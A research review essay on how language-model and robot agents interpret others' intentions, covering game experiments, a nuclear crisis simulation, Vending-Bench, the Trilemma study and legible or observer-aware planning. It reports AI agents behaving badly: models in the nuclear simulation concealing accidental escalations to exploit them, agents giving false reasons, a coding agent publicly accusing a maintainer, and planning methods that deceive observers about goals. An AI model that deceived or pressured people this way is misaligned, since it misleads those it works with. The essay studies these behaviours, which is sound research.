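A model's judgment also doesn't reliably predict what it will do. In one set of stories that Hosseini and colleagues used, models and people agreed on whether patients were responsible for their harmful habits, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. In the stories that varied what the patient could have known, the first question was who should receive the only available kidney: that patient, another patient with no harmful habits, or one of the two at random. People gave the kidney to the other patient in 67.6% of cases, while models did so in 9.4% of cases with extended reasoning and 24.7% without it. Most of the models chose the random option almost every time.

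The models usually wrote that the patient was responsible, but then rejected this as an unfair basis for a decision. They also rated a decision based on past behaviour as more unfair than people did (5.6 versus 3.9 out of 7).

This suggests that a model could blame B for a deletion without wanting to punish it. The model might still strike B in self-defence, because an agent that believes B is hostile has to consider what B will do next, whereas the patient's past drinking threatens nobody.

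In *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2024), Riemer and colleagues distinguish literal theory of mind, roughly the ability to answer questions about what others think or will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. A model that correctly predicts its partner will play rock every time, but keeps playing scissors, has literal but not functional theory of mind.

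Riemer and colleagues had language models play simple games with very simple partners, and found that a model could be good at reasoning about its partner but poor at responding to it, or the reverse. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this the "knowing-doing gap". A model with a high score on false-belief stories might therefore still retaliate after an accident, and one with a low score might still get along well with its partner.

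## What do language-model agents do when they misread another's action?

Language-model agents have responded to acts they took as hostile by ending cooperation, escalating a conflict, complaining to outsiders or confronting the other agent. Showing that they misread the act is harder, because an agent can do any of these things while judging the other correctly, or without judging it at all. These agents had to act, whereas models in story-based tests only have to give a verdict.

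### One defection and no second chance

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had three early models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. One partner was a program that defects in the first round and cooperates in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated with this program after the first defection, even when the researchers changed the order of the options, their labels or the currency of the payoffs.

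GPT-4's apparent grudge may just have been an attempt to earn points. When both players know how long the game will last, defecting is the standard rational choice, and it earns especially many points against a partner that keeps cooperating. Akata and colleagues also told GPT-4 that its partner would defect once and then cooperate. GPT-4 still defected in every round, so its behaviour didn't come from a failure to predict the partner.

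When the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player could sometimes make mistakes, it forgave that player's first defection and started cooperating again in round 3. The warning gave it no obvious reason to expect more points from cooperating, so a wish for points doesn't explain the change well. GPT-4 may have reinterpreted the defection as an accident, or taken the warning as a hint that the researchers wanted it to be forgiving.

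These results are from 2023, and the evidence about newer models is only indirect. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, which is inconsistently reported, the model mostly kept cooperating after its partner changed strategy. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises an earlier prisoner's dilemma tournament in which language models made nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini retaliated against defectors and exploited cooperators, while OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative even when this harmed them greatly. GPT-4's harshness therefore doesn't seem to be a fixed trait of OpenAI's models, but neither result shows how a 2026 model would treat a partner that defects only once.

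### A nuclear crisis with hidden accidents

Payne's own experiment put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, which makes 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model did three things:

1. It assessed the situation and its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
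3. It announced what it would do and then chose what it actually did, which could be different.

Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each option had a value between −95 and 1,000, which the models did not see.

The simulation also included accidents. When a model chose nuclear signalling or anything more severe, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing that choice with an option one to three steps higher. Only the model whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident. Accidents occurred on 46 turns across 18 of the 21 games and affected about 7% of all actions.

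Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear attacks were accidents. In one game it had chosen a final nuclear warning, one step lower. In the other it had chosen several tactical nuclear strikes, three steps lower, which it described as controlled and limited to military targets. (The paper's main text is clear on this, but some footnotes wrongly give all-out war as GPT-5.2's choice.) Gemini launched the only deliberate all-out attack.

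Accidents in this simulation only increased the severity of acts that were already threatening. A rival that saw hostility was therefore right that it faced a threat, and could be wrong only about how severe an action the other side had intended.

The program told each model when it had escalated by accident and prompted it to consider revealing this. No model ever told its opponent that an escalation was unintended, and some planned to benefit from the confusion. GPT-5.2 reasoned that one accident might convince Claude that it was willing to escalate unpredictably. Gemini planned to use its accidental reputation for recklessness to secure territory, and Claude planned to use an accident as cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. Silence may have been reasonable, since an opponent couldn't check whether an escalation was really an accident. A deliberate attacker could also claim it was one,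 as Au and Nau pointed out about apologies.

### Did the rivals recognise accidents?

Payne concludes that models interpreted their opponents' accidents as deliberate aggression. He calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character rather than their circumstances. His evidence is two quoted assessments. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had a consistent bias towards escalation and sent unreliable signals. After another, Gemini wrote that Claude had gone beyond its stated intent in four of the last five turns.

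The paper does not report how often the opponent recognised accidents. Calculating this would require counting how many of the 46 accidents the opponent considered possibly accidental and how many deliberate escalations it mistook for accidents. Both counts should be possible because Payne has published the full results.

The rivals also had good reason to assume intent. At the middle and high levels of escalation, Claude went further than it had announced in 60% to 70% of its actions. If 10% of all its actions at those levels were accidents, only about 15% of the ones that went further than announced were unintended, so an opponent with accurate beliefs would still consider each of them probably deliberate.

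The simulation itself encouraged the same reading. When a model's action at the nuclear level went far beyond what it had announced, the program recorded the action for the opponent under the heading "Betrayal Memory (significant past deceptions)". The record faded slowly and could influence the opponent for ten turns or more. The program compared only the announcement with the result, so a large accident would presumably have been recorded as a deception. This makes it hard to tell whether the models were biased or were responding to information the simulation gave them.

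GPT-5.2 also made the opposite mistake. When Claude deliberately went further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 concluded that Claude either didn't foresee how others would interpret its choices or couldn't control its own escalation. GPT-5.2 could therefore consider explanations other than aggression, although the ones it chose here were wrong.

### Expecting too little aggression, or too much

The models' forecasts show their errors more systematically, although they measure expected actions rather than beliefs about intent. The table gives the errors in points on the escalation scale, where neighbouring nuclear options are 50 to 150 points apart.

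| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of error | 97 | 85 | 149 |
| Average bias | Expected 43 too little | Expected 6 too much | Expected 55 too much |
| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 11% | 6% | 8% |
| Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use or higher | 64% | 86% | 79% |

When GPT-5.2 played against itself, its optimism did little harm. The game lasted the full 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. But GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline against the other two models, which learned that they could escalate safely.

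Payne suggests that Gemini's pessimism may explain its aggressive responses to perceived threats. That is plausible, but Claude had almost no bias and used tactical nuclear weapons in more of its games than Gemini did. An agent with an accurate model of its opponent can still attack if it expects to gain by it.

Some of the worst errors came from expecting a calm opponent to stay calm. GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive when a game had a deadline, and won six of its eight deadline games. In one of them, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 hadn't carried out a nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. In another, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only another threat. Claude and Gemini both missed a real danger because they relied on past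 behavior that was no longer a good guide, as did the storage agent that kept trusting a partner after an intruder had taken it over.

Gemini's deliberate all-out attack was preemptive. GPT-5.2 had announced a final nuclear warning three turns in a row, while its actual use of nuclear weapons increased more gradually. Gemini concluded that the announcements were hiding final preparations and that it was losing its chance to act first, so it attacked on turn 4. Gemini may well have been wrong, since GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out war in its 14 games. But it had reason to expect an attack, because its instructions stated that the opponent was preparing a massive first strike.

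### Instructions that urge escalation

Several of the scenarios push models towards attacking. In the first-strike scenario, each side reads that whoever strikes first will probably survive and that waiting means certain destruction. Another scenario states that all options must be considered when the alternative is national annihilation, and a third states that backing down will make allies defect. The rules also reward escalation by giving territory to the side that takes the more severe action.

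No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to concede. However, the instructions and scoring alone may explain this, because models were told to win a game in which a concession usually meant losing ground.

The instructions did not fully determine what the models did. In the first-strike scenario, Claude opened against Gemini by returning its forces to their original positions. It reasoned that its intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on a mistake could start the war it was trying to prevent. By turn 4 it was considering whether each side was mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack. Gemini de-escalated in response. Claude then gradually escalated and won, so its restraint may have been a tactic as much as an effort to avoid misunderstanding.

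Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions about everything he observed. He also expected newer models to replace these three soon, and they have. Every game used the same accident rule, so the tournament doesn't show how much accidents added to the escalation. Researchers could find out by replaying the same turns with and without a reminder that the other side's actions sometimes go wrong, similar to the sentence that changed GPT-4's behaviour.

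### Agents that accuse outsiders

Agents have also made accusations during ordinary work. Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, had models run a simulated vending machine business, with $500 to start and a fee of $2 a day. In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went wrong step by step:

1. It believed that its orders had arrived before they had, so it couldn't restock the machine.
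2. It thought that ten days without sales would end the business, when the actual condition was ten days without paying the fee.
3. It searched for a support team that did not exist, wrote urgent emails to imaginary executives, and announced that the business was closed.
4. It noticed that its account was still losing $2 a day, and tried to contact the FBI.

The simulation charged the fee automatically, as it had from the start. The model made the false accusation because it had mistakenly come to believe that it had closed the business, in which case a continuing charge would have been suspicious. A better estimate of how often other people commit crimes would not necessarily have prevented the accusation.

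The same model often did well in its other runs. Its average final worth was $2,218, the highest of any model and more than one human participant's $844. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. If only one of Claude's runs ended with a message to the authorities, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is from under 1% to about 72%. Much newer models have replaced this version of Claude, so even an exact rate would be weak evidence about agents in use now.

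In February 2026, a coding agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. A human maintainer rejected it because of a project policy, and the agent published a post accusing the maintainer of prejudice. The rejection was very weak evidence of prejudice, because an unprejudiced maintainer would have applied the same policy.

The post doesn't prove that the agent believed its accusation. It may have been trying to pressure the maintainer, or following instructions that encouraged combative replies. To distinguish these explanations, an investigator would need the agent's instructions and a complete record of its actions, and would ideally rerun the situation with different instructions.

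A single case can show that a behaviour is possible, and a detailed record can show what led up to it, but neither can show how common the behaviour is. People publicise incidents because they are unusual, and nobody counts the agents that accept a rejection and move on. The vending machine case reveals more about frequency because the researchers reported how many times they ran the model and how its other runs went.

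### When agents suspect each other of lying

In each run of the experiment in *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), five copies of one model acted as personal agents for employees of a fictional company. Two of the employees, Alice and Carol, had to divide two tasks between them, one of which meant working with Bob. Both privately wanted to avoid him because he had harassed them. Their agents knew this from private messages and had been told not to reveal it, but the agent for a colleague called Dan kept asking for reasons.

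The agents had reason to be distrustful, because under the strictest confidentiality instructions, 69% of Alice's and Carol's agents either made false claims or gave something true as their reason when it was not the real one.

To see how agents reacted, the researchers had a language model read the agents' reasoning, private notes and messages in 82 runs under those instructions and list every point at which one agent came to doubt another's honesty. It found 187 doubts that the agents did not dismiss, spread over 60 runs. Agents firmly concluded that the other was being dishonest in 93 cases and only suspected it in 94. They raised and then dismissed another 26 doubts.

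Agents expressed 62% of their doubts publicly in the company's chat, told only their own employee about another 18%, and did not visibly express the remaining 20%. In one run, Carol's agent suspected that Alice's agent was exaggerating a scheduling conflict. It replied by listing times when Alice was free and asking her to take the task with Bob. This reply was useful because it tested the stated reason without requiring Carol's agent to prove a motive.

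The study doesn't show how many of the doubts were correct, because the model that counted them did not check whether they were. About half (95) concerned claims about what someone had previously said or agreed, such as presenting a plan as settled when it wasn't. An agent can make such a claim because it has misread a conversation. In a related experiment, Alice's agent claimed that Carol had booked a meeting that Bob had booked. In its reasoning, the agent first attributed the booking to Carol, then noticed the message from Bob, called the matter confusing, and moved on. Taraz and colleagues count this as a false claim. Carol's agent could easily have taken it for a lie, but it seems to have resulted at least partly from confusion.

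An agent can also recognize that another agent's stated reason is false but misjudge its real motive. In another run, Carol's agent decided that Alice's agent was trying to win by "sabotage-by-stalemate" and publicly accused it of rewriting its reasons. The experiment had given Alice and Carol the same private reason for avoiding Bob. Carol's agent may have been right that Alice's stated reason wasn't the real one, but Alice's agent was probably trying to protect her rather than sabotage anything.

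These responses were mild, partly because the agents could do little except talk, claim tasks and appeal to a manager. The results don't show what the agents would do if they could delete one another's files or block one another's access. The results also come from a single scenario, and every agent in a run used the same model, so that model's habits could account for many of the run's doubts.

In 62 of the 82 runs, Alice's or Carol's agent also considered the harmless explanation that the other woman might be avoiding Bob too. In one run of the main experiment, this changed what the agent did. After proposing that Carol work with Bob, Alice's agent realised that Carol might have the same problem, stopped pressing her, and privately offered to take the matter to their manager together.

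Understanding the other side's reason did not always have this effect. Taraz and colleagues also ran versions in which Alice and Carol had already told each other that they wouldn't work with Bob. They examined 105 of these runs in which Alice's agent had read that conversation and then messaged Carol. In 74, the two agents' private messages included at least one cooperative gesture. In 26, the messages included no such gesture, and at least one agent urged the other to take the task with Bob.

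## How can an agent make its intentions readable to others?

An agent can make its intentions readable by choosing actions that serve its own goal well and other goals badly. It can also explain itself, but an explanation is good evidence only if a hostile agent would be less likely to give the same one. In most of the earlier examples, the observer alone had to tell harmless agents from hostile ones, but a harmless agent has a reason to help because it suffers from a false alarm.

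### Predictable and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two easily confused properties. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

In the workshop example, robot B could reach the charger in six moves by going either up or left first. Going up didn't help A tell where B was heading, because the rack with A's parts was also three rows up. Going left first would have made B's goal much clearer. If A initially put a 50% probability on B heading for the rack, one move left would reduce it to 19%, and three would reduce it to 0.5%.

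Legibility isn't always free. A robot hand reaching for one of two objects that stand close together may have to swing wide of the other object, which takes more effort than going straight. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, calculate how much such a movement reveals. If the hand starts at S and has followed a path ξ to the point Q, the observer's probability for goal G is

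$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) \propto \frac{e^{-C[\xi_{S \to Q}] - V_G(Q)}}{e^{-V_G(S)}}\,P(G)$$

C is the cost of the path so far, and V is the cost of the cheapest way to G from a given point. A goal becomes more probable if the path so far would be an efficient way to reach it. The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal, G*, over the whole movement:

$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \xi_{S \to \xi(t)})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}$$

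The weight f(t) is larger early in the movement, for example the time remaining.

Suppose B reaches across a bench for its own screwdriver, which lies 1.5 units to the right. One of A's parts lies 1.5 units to the left, and both objects are 3 units ahead. Before B moves, A considers them equally likely targets. If cost is half the squared speed, added up over the movement, the odds in favour of the screwdriver are e^(3x), where x is how far B's hand has moved to the right.

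| B's path | A's belief in the screwdriver after a quarter of the time | After half | Legibility score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 75% | 90% | 0.77 | 5.6 |
| Bends right by 0.75 | 94% | 99% | 0.89 | 7.1 |
| Bends right by 1.5 | 99% | 99.9% | 0.94 | 11.6 |

The smaller bend has a path cost 27% higher than the straight path and makes B's goal clear much sooner. The wider bend adds four times as much cost for a smaller improvement. Under the formula, an even wider bend would always score higher, because e^(3x) keeps growing. Dragan and Srinivasa noticed that this could make a robot's movements arbitrarily strange, so they capped the path cost.

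### What people make of it

Dragan and Srinivasa tested these ideas with 432 people recruited online. The participants watched videos in which a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person reached for one of two objects. Some stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and earlier correct answers scored higher. They averaged 6.75 for the legible movements and 5.73 for the direct ones, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. The difference between legible and direct movements was statistically significant, but it explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

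Other participants rated how well each movement matched their expectations. The direct path matched better for the dot and the person, but not for HERB. The researchers then asked five more people how they expected HERB to move and got five different answers. One person thought its big hand would knock over the other object, and another thought it would move one joint at a time. The robot had planned for an observer who expected the most direct path, but many observers expected something else.

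A second experiment tested how far a robot should exaggerate its movements. In it, 320 people watched the dot follow one of seven paths, with cost limits from the minimum up to 320. Legibility rose until the limit reached 40 and then stopped improving. In a follow-up, 90 people who saw only the first half of a movement were more confident about the goal at a limit of 40 than at 320. (The paper gives a p-value of 0.45 for this comparison, which doesn't fit the reported test statistic and is probably a misprint.) At 320, they were also more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither object.

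An agent that exaggerates too much can therefore lead an observer to consider explanations the agent hadn't planned for, such as a malfunction or a third goal. Such a misreading could be worse for a harmless agent than being hard to read.

An agent can learn what observers expect. *SLOT-V* (2022), for example, trains a model of the observer from data instead of assuming one. People can also get used to a robot, though Dragan and Srinivasa report that in their early tests this helped much less when the robot moved unnaturally.

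Legible movement may also make people more comfortable. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that predictable and legible motion improved performance and trust when people worked with a physical robot. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites other studies in which legible motion made people feel safer. But people can trust a robot more without judging its intentions more accurately.

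### Planning for an observer

The same idea applies to longer sequences of decisions. Miura and Zilberstein (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, start from an ordinary planning problem, where the agent's reward depends on the situation and its action. They then let the reward also depend on what an observer would believe. The agent maximises

$$E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, b_t)\right]$$

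where $b_t$ is the observer's estimated belief about the agent's type, such as its goal or its ability, and γ makes later rewards count less. To act legibly, the agent gets a higher reward the closer this belief is to the truth.

In one example, a self-driving car approaches a crosswalk and a pedestrian doesn't know whether it has detected them. The most legible policy is to start braking immediately and come to a complete stop. In another, a robot is stacking lettered blocks to spell either "ARMS" or "RAMS". The most efficient first step is the same for both words. A legible robot instead takes a first step that makes "RAMS" less efficient to spell than "ARMS".

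An agent can also demonstrate its ability. If the observer doubts that the robot can handle an oddly shaped block, the robot picks it up and puts it down again. One drawback, which Miura and Zilberstein don't discuss, is that observers are then more likely to see the agent's later accidents as deliberate. In the deleted-file example, doubling B's assumed competence raised A's suspicion after one deletion from 39% to 93%.

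Miura and Zilberstein prove that computing such plans is PSPACE-complete, which means that no fast general method is known and probably none exists. Their exact method could not solve some small problems within an hour and 2 GB of memory. A sampling method made the agent easier to interpret in every problem except one, where the ordinary plan was already the best. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) later added approximate methods with theoretical guarantees. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) covers observers that see only part of what happens.

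Miura and Zilberstein tested their plans on simulated observers that follow Bayes' rule, and left tests with people for later. They also assume that the observer only watches, so an agent that plans this way doesn't consider that the observer may step in or that a rival may use what the rival learns.

Readable intentions can help a rival. In Petran and Edelkamp's foraging game, players usually collected more food if they could predict where their opponent was heading, so a readable opponent would have been at a disadvantage. Miura and Zilberstein describe a 2018 method by Strouse and colleagues that can train an agent either to show its goal or to hide it. The method raises or lowers the mutual information between the agent's actions and its goal, which measures how much an observer can learn about the goal from an action. Suppose B goes to the charger and the rack equally often. If it always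 starts left for the charger and right for the rack, its first move gives an observer one bit of information, enough to identify its goal. An observer would learn nothing about the goal from the first move if B always started by going up.

But hiding a goal does not reduce an observer's suspicion. If A is worried about its parts and a third robot is competing for the charger, B may do better to send A a private message saying where it is going.

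### Surroundings that reveal goals

Sometimes it is easier to change an agent's surroundings than the agent itself. Keren, Gal and Karpas introduced this approach, called goal recognition design, in 2014. The designer tries to minimize worst-case distinctiveness, which is the largest number of steps an agent can take along a best route to one goal while also following a best route to another.

In the workshop, the number is three, because B can go up three times on a shortest route to either the charger or the rack. If someone puts a shelf on the cell directly above B's starting point, B has to go left or right on its first move, so the number falls to zero. Both trips still take six moves, so the shelf makes B's goal visible earlier without slowing it down. Moving the rack to two cells from the charger, on the same row, would instead raise the number to four, because B could then make one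 move left and three moves up on a shortest route to either.

Unlike legible motion, this works on agents that would prefer to hide their goals, but its guarantee applies only to agents that take a best route. With the shelf in place, no shortest route to the charger starts with a move to the right, so if A knew B was efficient, it could be certain after one such move that B was not heading there. If B sometimes wanders, Ramírez and Geffner's formula raises A's suspicion only from 5% to 28%.

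For software agents, the equivalent might be separate commands for clearing their own temporary files and for deleting shared ones. Using the command for shared files would then reveal more about what an agent was trying to do than using a single delete command for both.

### Messages about experiments and accidents

An agent's actions don't always show what it intended, particularly when they go wrong. *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2024) gives the example of a robot arm that sorts rubbish and sometimes drops an item in the wrong bin. If a nappy lands in the compost, an observer can't tell whether the arm slipped or the robot believes that nappies belong there. The robot can signal which bin it intends to use, but each signal carries a penalty, so it has to decide when one is worth sending.

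In the experiments, the observer assumes that an agent sends a true message 40% of the time, a false one 10% of the time and no message the rest of the time. If there are two possible explanations and one message for each, a message multiplies the odds of the explanation it supports by four. This model treats false messages as random errors, so a liar could easily exploit an observer that used it.

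An announcement before an act can be harder to exploit than an excuse after it. Suppose B tells storage agent A that it is about to test the delete command, and A backs up its files. If B is only experimenting, it still learns just as much. In the earlier example, a hostile B would use 1 unit of effort to gain 4 units from the loss of A's file. With a backup, deleting the file leaves B 1 unit worse off instead of 3 units better off. A can therefore accept the announcement without deciding whether B is honest. However, the warning can spoil some experiments, such as one testing how A reacts to a surprise.

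Reporting an accident afterwards gives weaker evidence, because the harm has already happened. Suppose benign agents report 90% of the deletions they cause by accident, while hostile agents falsely report 30% of theirs as accidents. A report would reduce A's suspicion from 39% to 17%, while discovering an unreported deletion would raise it to 82%.

Once most benign agents report their accidents, silence becomes strong evidence of hostility, which gives benign agents a good reason to report. In Payne's nuclear simulation, by contrast, the models all kept quiet about their accidents. Treating silence as evidence of hostility also harms a benign agent that doesn't notice its own mistake, so A should find silence suspicious only if B would probably have known about the deletion.

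### When a signal is believable

A signal is believable if sending it is worthwhile for a benign agent but not for a hostile one. Requiring a large sacrifice to send the signal isn't enough by itself, because a hostile agent may have more to gain and be willing to sacrifice more.

Suppose that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, B defects by accident, and A will defect for the rest of the game unless B apologises. If B is benign and n rounds remain, forgiveness is worth 2n points to B, because it will get 3 points a round instead of 1. If B plans to defect again immediately, forgiveness is worth only 4 points, because B gets 5 instead of 1 in the next round and then A stops cooperating.

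A benign B and a cheating B both gain from a free apology, so A learns nothing from it. If B must give up between 4 and 2n points to apologize, where n is the number of rounds left, only a benign B gains by apologizing. For example, if B gives up 5 points with ten rounds left, a benign B ends up 15 points ahead and a cheat ends up 1 point behind. With only two rounds left, no amount distinguishes them, because forgiveness is worth 4 points to both.

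A more patient cheat could also gain by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth, which would leave it 17 points ahead. Even so, A does much better by accepting this apology than by refusing it, because it gets nine rounds of cooperation. The apology gives B a reason to behave well for most of the game, though it doesn't show that B is benign.

The same payment deters the "hypocrite" that Au and Nau described, which passes off deliberate defections as accidents. Each extra defection earns it 2 points, so a 5-point payment each time makes the trick unprofitable. A benign agent must also pay for every real accident, which gives it a reason to be more careful. If the payment goes to A, it more than makes up for the 3 points A lost.

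Taking a risk can also be evidence of someone's intentions. The German soldier who apologised in the trenches exposed himself to British fire to do it, which a soldier expecting a fight would have been less likely to do.

Legible behaviour is believable for the same reason. Moving left adds nothing to B's trip if it is going to the charger, but each move left adds two moves to a trip to the rack. A deceptive B could move left three times, reduce A's suspicion to almost nothing and then turn round. It would need 12 moves instead of 6, and would accept the longer trip if A's parts were worth it. A should therefore keep watching, since B can't reach the rack without coming back into view on the right.

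Miura and Zilberstein's 2021 framework can plan this kind of deception by rewarding the agent for the observer's belief in a false goal. They warn that this fails if the observer knows it is being manipulated, because an observer who sees the agent head for Y may then conclude that the agent really wants X. A harmless agent can have the same problem, since a very suspicious observer may mistake its openness for a bluff. But even a suspicious observer has reason to believe what it sees if a hostile agent would lose more by bluffing than it could gain.

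### Letting others read the code

A software agent can let others read the program that makes its decisions. In game theory, a program equilibrium occurs when each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs, and no player could do better by submitting a different one. Lin and colleagues credit the idea to Tennenholtz (2004). Program equilibrium allows cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

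The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, and neither player gains by switching to a program that always defects. But one extra space in the other program's text prevents cooperation.

FairBot, which Lin and colleagues credit to Barasz and colleagues (2014), looks at what the other program does instead. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. When two FairBots meet, each needs a proof about the other, which seems circular. A result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves this:

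1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If P is provable, each FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, so P is true.
3. Step 2 can itself be proved. By Löb's theorem, whenever "if P is provable, then P is true" can be proved, P can be proved too.
4. Both FairBots therefore find a proof of P, and cooperate.

FairBot can't prove that a program that always defects will cooperate with it, so it defects too. Showing its code therefore doesn't make FairBot easy to exploit, whereas a program that always cooperated would be easy to exploit if others could read its code.

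No general method can work out what every possible program will do, and most learning agents store their policies as millions of numbers that other agents can't interpret. Lin and colleagues avoid the second problem by having a language model write each agent's policy as ordinary code. The model reads the opponent's program, writes a program in response, and improves it using error reports and scores from test games. They report that this method solved several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task on a grid. They credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) with first using language models this way, in games where players can read each other's code.

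The players gain by working together in the tasks Lin and colleagues used, so the results don't show whether a language model would detect hostile code. A hostile agent could use misleading names and comments to make its program look harmless, much as the label "chance of winning" could mislead a reader of the poker program. The reader could run the code on test cases, but a program might behave well only during tests. The reader would also need assurance that the other agent actually runs the program it shared.

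Knowing a partner's policy doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Weis and colleagues told some agents about their partners at the start, and those agents ended up defecting. FairBot avoids this outcome by cooperating only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, which gives the other program a reason to cooperate.
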